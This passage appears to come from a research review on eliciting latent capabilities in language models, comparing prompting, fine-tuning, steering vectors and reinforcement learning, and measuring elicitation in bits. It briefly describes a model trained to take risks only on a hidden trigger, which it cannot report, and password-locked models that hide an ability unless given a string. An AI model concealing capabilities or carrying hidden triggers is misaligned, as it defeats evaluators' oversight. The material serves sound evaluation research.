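Neither of those studies compared fine-tuning with adding demonstrations. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, did so with 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They gave Llama and Mistral models up to five demonstrations, or fine-tuned them to about the same accuracy and gave them none. In each layer, they grouped the questions by the similarity of their activations at the last token. They then used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one, to compare these groups with the questions' subjects and with the letters of the correct answers:

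| Model | Subject, early layers, five demonstrations | Answer, late layers, five demonstrations | Answer, late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |

Without demonstrations, the match with subjects stayed below 0.27, and fine-tuning changed the early layers little. Thus, although the two methods had similar scores, demonstrations mainly changed how the early layers organised the questions, while fine-tuning mainly changed how the later layers separated the answers.

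The early-layer result has a possible confound. The pool had only five demonstrations per subject, so two questions on the same subject probably came with the same five. Their activations might be similar only because their prompts were. This confound can't explain why fine-tuned models separate the answers more sharply, but sharper separation doesn't necessarily mean better answers, since a model can put every question on the right side of a boundary without forming tight groups.

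The late layers of the 70B model looked much the same under both methods. Doimo and colleagues suggest that prompted and fine-tuned models become more alike as they get larger and more accurate. If so, results from small models may exaggerate the difference between the methods in the models evaluators care about most. The evidence for this trend is thin, though, because it comes mainly from one model, and Llama 2 70B showed it less clearly.

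### Training a model to match its prompted self

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, went beyond comparing activations and tried to close the gap. They first fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on a few examples, and compared their attention outputs with those of the original models given the same examples as demonstrations. The two were most alike in the first and last layers and least alike in the middle. The researchers then added a stage before fine-tuning:

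1. Run the model with demonstrations, and record its attention outputs in every layer as it writes an answer.
2. Remove the demonstrations, and train the model until its attention outputs on the same answer match the recording.
3. Fine-tune it on the correct answers as usual.

All the methods used the same examples. These are average accuracies for Qwen3 4B with four of them:

| Task | Demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Matching only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
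|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Sentiment of financial news | 63.6% | 67.4% | 63.1% | 78.7% |
| Science questions | 87.7% | 88.3% | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| School maths problems | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |

Matching alone trains the model only to process the question as it did with demonstrations, not to give the correct answer. On film reviews, it still recovered most of the advantage that demonstrations had over fine-tuning. So changes to the weights can reproduce much of the effect of demonstrations, but ordinary fine-tuning on four examples often fails to produce them. If an evaluator fine-tunes on very little data and gets a poor result, the cause may therefore be a weak training signal rather than the limit of the model.

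It is less clear that the gain comes from copying the prompted model's internal computation. Matching activations gives the model thousands of numbers to imitate per token, while ordinary fine-tuning gives it one correct token, and the extra detail might help by itself. Mishra and colleagues tested this by training small Llama models on the prompted model's full set of next-token probabilities, without matching activations. On school maths, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 36.1%, almost as high as the 37.0% from training on activations and answers together. On film reviews, it rose from 52.3% to 55.9%, compared with 66.9% for the combined method. More detailed targets could therefore explain most of the gain on maths, but not on film reviews. The film-review scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points for the combined method.

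The study also compares the directions in which each method changed the weights. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning had almost no overlap with those from matching, while models that went through both stages shared about 39% of their directions with models that had only been matched. Mishra and colleagues infer that fine-tuning alone practically can't reach the changes that matching finds. But two random sets of 8 directions among 2,000 would overlap by only about 0.4%, so two ordinary fine-tuning runs might also look unrelated. The 39% overlap is also unsurprising, since the second stage starts from the weights the first stage produced.

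### Performance on new inputs

If prompting and fine-tuning rely on different computations, they should fail on different inputs. In 2023, Mosbach and colleagues compared the two methods on models of the same size and found that, with enough training data, fine-tuning could be more robust when the test data differed from the examples. Earlier comparisons had seemed to favor prompting, but Doimo and colleagues note that some of them compared large prompted models with smaller fine-tuned ones.

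With only four examples, neither fine-tuning nor prompting with demonstrations is consistently better. Mishra and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on six combinations of short-answer datasets in which the test questions came from a different source than the examples. Each method won three, often by wide margins. When the examples were film reviews, fine-tuning scored 68.4% on financial news and demonstrations scored 41.9%, but on lines of poetry demonstrations led 65.1% to 56.5%. An average over all six combinations would hide these differences.

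Fine-tuning and prompting differed more consistently in calibration. Expected calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Across the 11 short-answer tests, including those with familiar data, this error was larger after fine-tuning than with demonstrations in ten and equal in one. For news categories, it was 0.52 after fine-tuning and 0.13 with demonstrations. A fine-tuned model's probabilities could easily mislead an evaluator who uses them to judge how close the model came to the right answer.

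More training data usually tips the balance towards fine-tuning, but by very different amounts. Janapati and Ji compared ten demonstrations with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, averaged over four models:

| Task | Ten demonstrations | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 43.1% | 67.6% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 51.9% | 70.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 49.2% | 50.0% |
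| MMLU | 53.1% | 54.2% |

On the first two tasks, fine-tuning may have taught the models how the datasets distinguish between labels, or improved the underlying judgement. On the last two, which depend more on stored knowledge, a hundred times as many examples added about one point. You would expect this if both methods rely on the same knowledge and look it up in the same way, but the scores could also be close by coincidence.

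## Comparing fine-tuning with steering

Every weight change from fine-tuning shifts the model's activations, and an evaluator could in principle add that shift directly. Whether this works in practice depends on how complicated the shift is. If one fixed vector is enough to reproduce the shift, fine-tuning and steering are hardly separate attempts to elicit a capability.

### When a weight change amounts to a shift

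Fine-tuning and steering are identical when training changes only biases. A bias is a vector that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. *Label-free steering* (2026) describes a kind of reinforcement learning that trains one bias vector per layer and freezes everything else. This is fine-tuning because it changes the model's parameters, and it is steering because it only adds a fixed vector to each layer's activations.

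Most fine-tuning changes matrices instead. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, then

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

The shift ΔWh depends on the input. If ΔW has rank one, the shift always lies along the same line, but its size and sign still vary.

MLPs are more complicated, because they have a nonlinear step between two matrices. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out what a small update does to them. A simple MLP computes

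output = W₂φ(W₁h)

where φ is the nonlinear function. Let m = φ(W₁h) be the activations of the neurons, and let D be a diagonal matrix with the slope of φ at each neuron. For small changes, the output then changes by approximately

steering the input: W₂DW₁Δh

fine-tuning the weights: W₂DΔW₁h + ΔW₂m

The steering term equals the first fine-tuning term if W₁Δh = ΔW₁h. The second fine-tuning term, ΔW₂m, comes from the change in the output matrix and has no counterpart in the steering equation. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated MLP, which splits the first term in two, but steering still has no counterpart to ΔW₂m.

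Suppose a single neuron has W₁ = 1, W₂ = 3 and a φ that leaves positive numbers unchanged, so an input h of 2 gives 6. Raising W₁ to 1.1 gives 6.6, and so does adding 0.2 to the input. But for an input of 4, the new weight gives 13.2, while adding 0.2 gives 12.6. To match the new weight on every input, the amount added has to be 0.1h instead of a constant.

The equivalence therefore usually requires a shift that depends on the input, and Adila and colleagues note that it may not hold for large updates. Even for small updates, an exact match is unlikely. An MLP typically has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so W₁Δh = ΔW₁h has more equations than unknowns.

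### Where to add the shift

Steering after the MLP can supply the missing term. But fine-tuning can also change the attention heads, and in a small Llama model the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the layer's total output. Adila and colleagues therefore recommend steering after the layer has added all its updates to the residual stream. Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations there reproduces the fine-tuned state by definition, just as Heyman and Vandeputte's Δ reproduces the effect of a prompt.

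To test whether a simple function could compute this difference, Adila and colleagues trained a small adapter after every layer. Each adapter uses the current activation to compute a shift. Across six tasks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy stayed within a point of full fine-tuning, although the adapters had at most 0.04% as many parameters as the model.

Constant vectors worked well on only some tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, they matched full fine-tuning on yes/no questions (91.7% against 91.6%) but not on school maths problems (39.7% against 44.0%). In Qwen3 4B, they were 12 points behind full fine-tuning on ListOps, which requires working through long nested operations. The adapters were only 3 points behind on that task, which suggests that the shift needs to vary with the input.

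Training fine-tuning and steering together is more informative than comparing their accuracy. When Adila and colleagues trained a steering adapter and a LoRA add-on together in Llama 3.2 1B, the two pushed the activations in similar directions unless the researchers forced them to differ. Fine-tuning and steering therefore tend to produce overlapping solutions when trained on the same data.

Fine-tuning and steering still can't make exactly the same changes. A layer outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F(x) is its update. Fine-tuning the MLP changes only F(x), while steering after the layer changes the sum. Suppose F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The layer then outputs −1 for an input of −1, and 2 for an input of 1. Doubling F(x) leaves the first output at −1 and raises the second to 3, but multiplying both outputs by the same number can't do this. This restriction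 is weaker in a real model, where x and F(x) can point in different directions.

### Fine-tuning that had learned one vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found the clearest case of overlap, a steering vector inside a fine-tuned model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, they studied models that draw conclusions that aren't stated in their training data. For example, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between real cities and a city with a codename such as "City 12345", then asked the model which city the codename referred to. In other tasks, the model had to describe a function after seeing only its inputs and outputs, or say whether it was inclined to take risks after training on risky choices.

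They fine-tuned one layer with a LoRA add-on of rank 64, which can write in up to 64 independent directions. They recorded what the add-on contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the add-on was writing almost entirely along a single line, even on the unrelated text.

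This doesn't quite make it a constant vector, because its size and sign could still change. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted the direction, gave it a fixed length and added it to the original model. On the function 3x + 2, this worked about as well as the add-on in early layers, but less reliably and with worse generalisation. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on the tasks about risk, functions and cities. But for functions and cities, the researchers added the vector only at the codename, so they supplied the condition for applying it.

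The trained vectors had little similarity to the ones you might expect, such as the activations for "London" minus those for a codename that stands for London. Repeated training runs gave vectors that were dissimilar to one another. Dissimilar vectors can have much the same effect, as Venkatesh and Kurapath also found.

A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the input. In another task, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. A vector added at the last token of every prompt achieved nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably makes later attention heads look for something that only prompts with the trigger contain. When the researchers restored the original attention queries (the vectors that determine what a head looks for) at that token, the trigger stopped working. But neither LoRA nor the vector enabled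 the model to report that it had a trigger, which was the actual test of out-of-context reasoning.

### Traits and capabilities

Caution and risk-taking are traits, not skills. Chen and colleagues (2025) found related evidence using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy. The further fine-tuning moved a model along one of these directions, the more strongly the model tended to show the trait.

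A single vector may suit traits better than capabilities. Greater caution pushes answers to many questions in the same direction, whereas each maths problem needs a different answer. A constant vector can make a model start a calculation, but other parts of the model have to carry it out. The codenamed cities fall in between, because the vector only has to point to a city whose facts the model already knows. The poor results on ListOps fit this explanation, but a proper test would compare traits and capabilities in the same models with the same training method.

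### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Reasoning models are a harder test, because they have clearly gained something from fine-tuning. They write out long solutions, check their work and try other approaches, and they score much higher than their base models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to recreate this improvement by steering the base model. Their method has four steps:

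1. Collect sentences from the reasoning model's solutions and average the activations within each one. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a few features from a learned list, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. Another language model names the categories, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Answer Declaration".
2. Run the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and find the tokens it would have chosen differently. Use the reasoning model's activations to assign a category to each of these points.
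3. Train one steering vector per category in the base model, to make the reasoning model's token more likely at these points. A small network learns how strongly to apply each vector.
4. Let the base model write new solutions while the reasoning model runs alongside. Whenever the two would choose different tokens, use the reasoning model's activations to pick a category and apply its vector to the base model.

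The result is a hybrid. The base model writes every token, but the reasoning model determines when to steer and with which vector. Venhoff and colleagues measured the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, the base scored 61.1% on the MATH500 maths test, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap. These are the results for all nine pairs:

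| Reasoning model | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 | Held-out MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained by reinforcement learning** | | | | |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% | 5–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 88% | 50% | 49% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 94% | 60% | 49% | 12% |
| **Trained on another model's reasoning** | | | | |
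| R1-Distill 1.5B | −3% | 6% | −9% | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill 8B | −3% | 1% | −6% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 22% | 18% | 15% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 32% | 15% | 13% | 23–24% |
| **Both** | | | | |
| QwQ 32B | 29% | 14% | 16% | 22–29% |

The average is 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. For the distilled models, which were trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, the paper gives about 11%. The 11% matches the average when QwQ is included, but the four purely distilled models average 8%.

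Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already perform, while distillation teaches new steps. The 32B models make the best comparison because they share a base model and score almost the same on GSM8K after training. On GSM8K, the hybrid closed 94% of the gap to the model trained by reinforcement learning and 32% of the gap to the distilled one.

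Although the hybrid recovered 76% of the gap on average, it recovered only about 50% to 60% for the 7B and 32B models on the two sets of harder problems. It recovered nearly all of the gap for the 0.5B model, but that gap was only 9 points on MATH500. So steering missed much of what reinforcement learning added in the cases with the largest gaps.

### How much does the construction itself supply?

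The hybrid relies on the reasoning model partly to train its vectors, which learn from that model's tokens on 9,794 questions, about half of them from the MATH training set. Training a vector is a form of fine-tuning, so its success shows that a small change is enough, not that the base model already had the ability. Still, 5 to 15 vectors can't store the answers to hundreds of test questions, so much of the ability must come from the base model.

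Second, the reasoning model processes the hybrid's partial solution at every token. Its activations determine what kind of step should come next, and disagreement between the two models marks where the base model is about to depart from what the reasoning model would do. Working out that a result needs checking may be most of the difficulty in a hard problem.

Venhoff and colleagues tested each part of the construction in the 1.5B and 32B models trained by reinforcement learning. The full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of equal length made the hybrids perform worse than the base models. Steering at random positions recovered −8% of the gap in the small model and 28% in the large one. The vectors and the timing therefore both matter, but these tests don't show whether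 the base model could have determined the timing itself. Training a rule to set the timing from the base model's activations alone would test this.

The prompts also differed, as the reasoning models were told to reason step by step, while the base model and the hybrid received only the question. Leaving out the instruction ensured that the vectors, not the prompt, caused the hybrid's improvement. But the instruction might have improved the base model too, which could explain part of the gap. The difference between the two 32B models is harder to explain this way, since their base model and its prompt were the same.

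Another result suggests a simpler explanation for how the vectors work. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team also combined a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning, but without steering vectors. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. Where its predictions differed most from a trained model's, the researchers took the next token from the trained model instead. With one trained model, replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched the trained model's own accuracy. With a stronger one, replacing about 8% raised accuracy to 44%. Putting a similarly small share of the base model's tokens into the trained models' solutions removed their advantage.

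Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens can't work just by pushing the model towards particular words. These results weaken that argument, because the right words at a few percent of positions can be enough. Where the trained and base models differed most, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for one training method and more than 90% for the other. A vector might therefore only need to change which of the base model's highly ranked tokens comes first, without activating anything as specific as a "problem decomposition" mechanism.

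This explanation still supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly reorders options the base model already has, but it accounts for the distilled models differently. The Qwen team found that supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. The hybrid may therefore have recovered little from distilled models because it had more tokens to correct, not because distillation taught new kinds of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that better vectors might recover more.

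### Removing the reasoning model

Reinforcement learning can also train the vectors directly, with no reasoning model to copy or to control the timing. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer and added it at every token. They compared the results with reinforcement learning on all the weights. These are accuracies after training and testing on GSM8K:

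| Model | Before training | Steering vectors | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

The vectors recovered between 88% and 100% of the gap, so steering evidently doesn't need a separate model to control when the vectors are applied, at least on school maths. Later layers can respond differently to the same vector in different contexts, as they did in the trigger experiment.

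The starting scores for two of the base models are misleadingly low. A solution earned a reward only if its final answer was in a box, and base models are unlikely to box their answers. Venhoff and colleagues, who used another language model to grade the answers, measured 51.9% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 45.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K before any steering. The prompts also differed, but much of the apparent jump from about 1% to over 70% must come from formatting. The post-trained Llama is a better guide to the real improvement because it started at 66%.

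A follow-up shows how simple part of the improvement can be. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a vector at the last layer recovered more than half of the gain from full training. No later layer could process this vector, so it could only make some tokens more likely than others. Its main effect was to make the model start its answer with "To", as in "To solve this".

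The researchers then added "To" to the end of each prompt without steering the model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. Reinforcement learning, steering and the one-word prompt change all improved how the model began its solutions. An evaluator who counted them as three independent methods would overestimate how thoroughly she had tested the model.

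By the end of the network, the shifts caused by vectors at earlier layers were similar to each other (cosine similarities of at least 0.75) but much less similar to the shift caused by the last-layer vector (about 0.21). The second-to-last layer's vector worked largely through the following MLP and also favoured words such as "calculations". So choosing the first word explains only part of the improvement.

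### A signal that only the fine-tuned model used

Steering can also fail in the base model even when the relevant signal is present. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares backtracking, where a model stops and tries a different approach, in Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version, R1-Distill 8B.

The researchers ran the base model on the distilled model's solutions and recorded its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the average activation over the solutions to get a steering vector. When they added this vector to the distilled model, it wrote words such as "wait" more often. Neither this vector nor one taken from the distilled model's own activations had that effect on the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

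The vector didn't directly make "wait" more likely, so it probably represents something that precedes backtracking, such as a reason for doubt. Ward and colleagues infer that fine-tuning connected a signal the base model already had to a new behaviour, so the two models share a representation but use it differently. This pair of models is also one of the pairs for which Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered almost nothing, even though they trained their vectors to work in the base model.

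The evidence comes from one pair of models, and the vector explains only part of the behaviour. Its direction was present in much of the text, including where no backtracking followed, and the distilled model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though the vector had a larger effect. Even so, a failed steering attempt isn't strong evidence that fine-tuning will fail too, because the base model may contain the right signal but lack the connections that would turn it into behaviour.

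### Can reinforcement learning extend what a base model can solve?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should be able to find the same solutions given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

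A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising the 1% to 50% would greatly improve its score on one attempt but hardly change its score on 256 attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning often improved pass@1 without raising pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered pass@k. Training can make a model's attempts more alike, so the trained model may lose some of the rare approaches that the base model would eventually have tried.

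The training method itself helps to explain this. A common version has the model attempt each problem several times, gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0, and calculates

advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore has no correct solution to reinforce on the problems where a new ability would be most useful.

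Cai and colleagues tried to get around this. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it on solutions from a teacher model. They then applied reinforcement learning to a wider set of problems. Across five models and three maths tests, their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

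The training extended what the models could solve within 256 attempts, but the teacher's solutions may have provided the new ideas, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' findings about reinforcement learning alone. It also shows that a small amount of teaching followed by reinforcement learning can exceed a base model's pass@256.

Pass@256 is an imperfect measure of a base model's limits. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model making hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right one by faulty reasoning. Cai and colleagues cite studies that reached more optimistic conclusions about reinforcement learning when they also assessed the reasoning.

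The answer may also depend on the task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both the number of attempts and the number of times an agent can interact with its environment. When agents used tools, the advantage of reinforcement learning over the base model grew with more attempts, whereas in maths it shrinks. The suggested reason is that the agent has to combine several steps, each depending on what the tools return, and repeated sampling from the base model doesn't produce the right combination. Finding and exploiting a software flaw also involves such steps, so hundreds of failed attempts by a base model may be weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could get it to do.

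## Deciding whether training revealed a capability or taught it

When every prompt fails but a fine-tuned model succeeds, training may have revealed an ability the original model already had, or it may have taught a new one. The evaluator can't tell which from the scores, because either case can produce 0% before training and 90% afterwards.

Whether training revealed a capability or taught it affects how worrying that capability is. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with very limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Researchers have therefore tried to tell the two apart by measuring how much training had to add to the model, in trained parameters or in bits.

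### How few parameters are enough?

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) treats elicitation as fine-tuning only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. It measures how much of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this training recovers. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of the billions in a typical language model. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, and model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and also when models used more computation to answer.

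These counts are upper bounds on the number needed. If 100 random parameters are enough, a better-chosen set might be smaller.

If training changes only a few parameters, that suggests it revealed a capability rather than taught it, because so few numbers can't store much. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about two sentences of plain text. Choosing the parameters at random adds no information about the task, since the choice doesn't depend on it. Training therefore can't have stored a large body of new facts, but 200 bytes might be enough for a short rule, such as "give the answer in reverse order". So a tiny update is better evidence that training didn't teach new facts than that it didn't teach a new procedure.

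Recovery followed a logistic curve, which rises smoothly in an S-shape, so the curve doesn't show where training stopped revealing the capability and started teaching it. The ceiling is also ambiguous, because if full fine-tuning taught the model something, the last part of the gap may be new ability even if the first half was latent.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the budget further. In their method, each trained number sets the strength of a fixed random change to a group of weight matrices, so a handful of numbers can affect the whole network. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K school maths problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of worked solutions:

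| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. According to Morris and colleagues, this is probably because a written solution contains wording and layout that the model also has to learn to predict. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, almost all of it about the task. The same improvement in the same model can therefore require changing few parameters with one training signal and many with another, so the number of parameters doesn't measure a property of the model alone.

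The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The paper elsewhere lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, which would mean that training 13 parameters added only three or four points. The improvement is clearer on the harder MATH500 test, where training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6%. Full training reached 78.2%, so the 13 parameters achieved about 74% of the gain from full training.

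Even a real gain might not come from better reasoning. The last-layer vector in the section on steering got much of its effect by making the model start its answers with "To", and 13 parameters could easily encode such a change. Qwen models also needed fewer parameters than Llama models, perhaps because the Qwen models had seen similar problems before. If so, the update may have unlocked memorised material as well as an ability to solve new problems.

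### Counting the information in bits

Donoway and colleagues measure the information itself. Their quantity, excess description length (EDL), is the amount of information that training takes from the examples and that helps the model predict new answers. It builds on the standard training loss, which in bits is

loss = −log₂(probability the model gives to the correct answer)

A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/64 costs 6 bits. For n training examples,

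EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before any training, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second after training on the first, and so on. L is the average loss on new test questions after all training, including any further passes through the same examples.

The sum is the total length of the messages it would take to send the answers to a colleague who has the questions and an identical copy of the model. You both train on each answer before you send the next, so the messages can get shorter as the model improves. The second term, n × L, is the total length needed to send n new answers using the finished model. The difference is the part of the original messages that the model absorbed and can apply to new questions.

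Suppose two models each start with a loss of 6 bits on some task and finish with a test loss of 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 71%. These are invented losses on eight examples, each measured before the model trains on it:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revealing** | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
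| **Teaching** | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 32.5 |

The first model has an EDL of 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6 bits, and the second has 32.5 − 8 × 0.5 = 28.5 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model had to absorb almost five times as much information.

Training only had to determine which task the first model performed. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already give each of these answers, one training example may be enough to select the intended kind. In the terms of the first section, that training example changes task selection but not task execution.

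A low EDL isn't enough to identify revealing, however. Here is what happens if training stops after two, four or eight examples, assuming that the second model's test loss is 5.5 bits after two examples and 4 bits after four:

| Training examples | Revealing: EDL | Per example | Teaching: EDL | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 3 | 12 − 11 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 1.5 | 22.5 − 16 = 6.5 | 1.6 |
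| 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.75 | 32.5 − 4 = 28.5 | 3.6 |

After two examples, EDL is lower when training teaches an ability than when it reveals one, because the model being taught has learned almost nothing yet. An evaluator should therefore compare EDL with the improvement in performance, and check how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily when training reveals an ability and to rise at first when training teaches one.

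### When the bits mislead

When training teaches a capability, EDL per example rises at first but later falls. Donoway and colleagues model a task with K separate pieces of knowledge, where each training example covers one piece at random. EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 × K examples, then falls because most new examples repeat something the model has already learned. With 50 pieces, the peak comes at around 90 examples. If the evaluator's smallest training set has 200 examples, she'll see only the decline and may wrongly conclude that training revealed the capability.

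Formatting can cause errors in both directions. A model usually learns an answer format quickly, which can make EDL per example drop before the model has begun to learn the task. Training that taught a capability can then look as if it only revealed one. A model that already has the capability still has to learn the format, which raises its total EDL and can make the capability look newly taught. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or getting the format right beforehand.

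Rare skills are easy to overlook. A skill that reduces the loss by 5 bits on 1% of test questions reduces the average loss by only 0.05 bits. A model could therefore learn a dangerous new technique without much effect on EDL. The evaluator can guard against this by measuring EDL separately on the questions that need the technique.

A poor training set-up has the opposite effect. If the learning rate is too low, a model that already has the ability might improve so slowly that its losses look like the teaching row in the invented example. EDL always depends on the training method, so Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models or tasks. When a single model has a high EDL, it makes sense to try other learning rates. If one of them reaches the same test loss with far fewer bits, the high EDL was due to the training set-up rather than the model. Morris and colleagues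 tried seven learning rates because the best rate changes with the number of trained parameters.

The definition also covers only supervised fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, so EDL can't yet settle whether reinforcement learning gives reasoning models new abilities.

### Experiments with a known answer

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several model families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When models already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough for them to reach a large share of their best performance. Reaching a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information when models had to learn the capability.

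This comparison depends on knowing which abilities the models started with, and nobody has a full list of what an ordinary language model can do. The most useful experiments therefore control the model's prior knowledge. Donoway and colleagues summarise a set of these experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a collection of simple children's stories.

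In one experiment, researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a related task. The earlier training changed the EDL pattern from teaching to revealing and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation across tasks, because the researchers supplied the ability. A replication should also test the effect of first teaching an unrelated skill in the same format, since part of the reduction could come from familiarity with numbers or short answers.

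Another control used randomly shuffled labels, which gave the model the same amount of training but nothing useful to learn. EDL fell to nearly zero, so the measure doesn't simply increase with the amount of training.

Password-locked models offer another test with a known answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a certain string.

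The summary also reports that small add-ons such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning when they have to absorb too many bits per trained parameter. This happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for latent abilities and at more than 1 bit for new ones. That order may seem backwards, and Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for these thresholds is still an open question.

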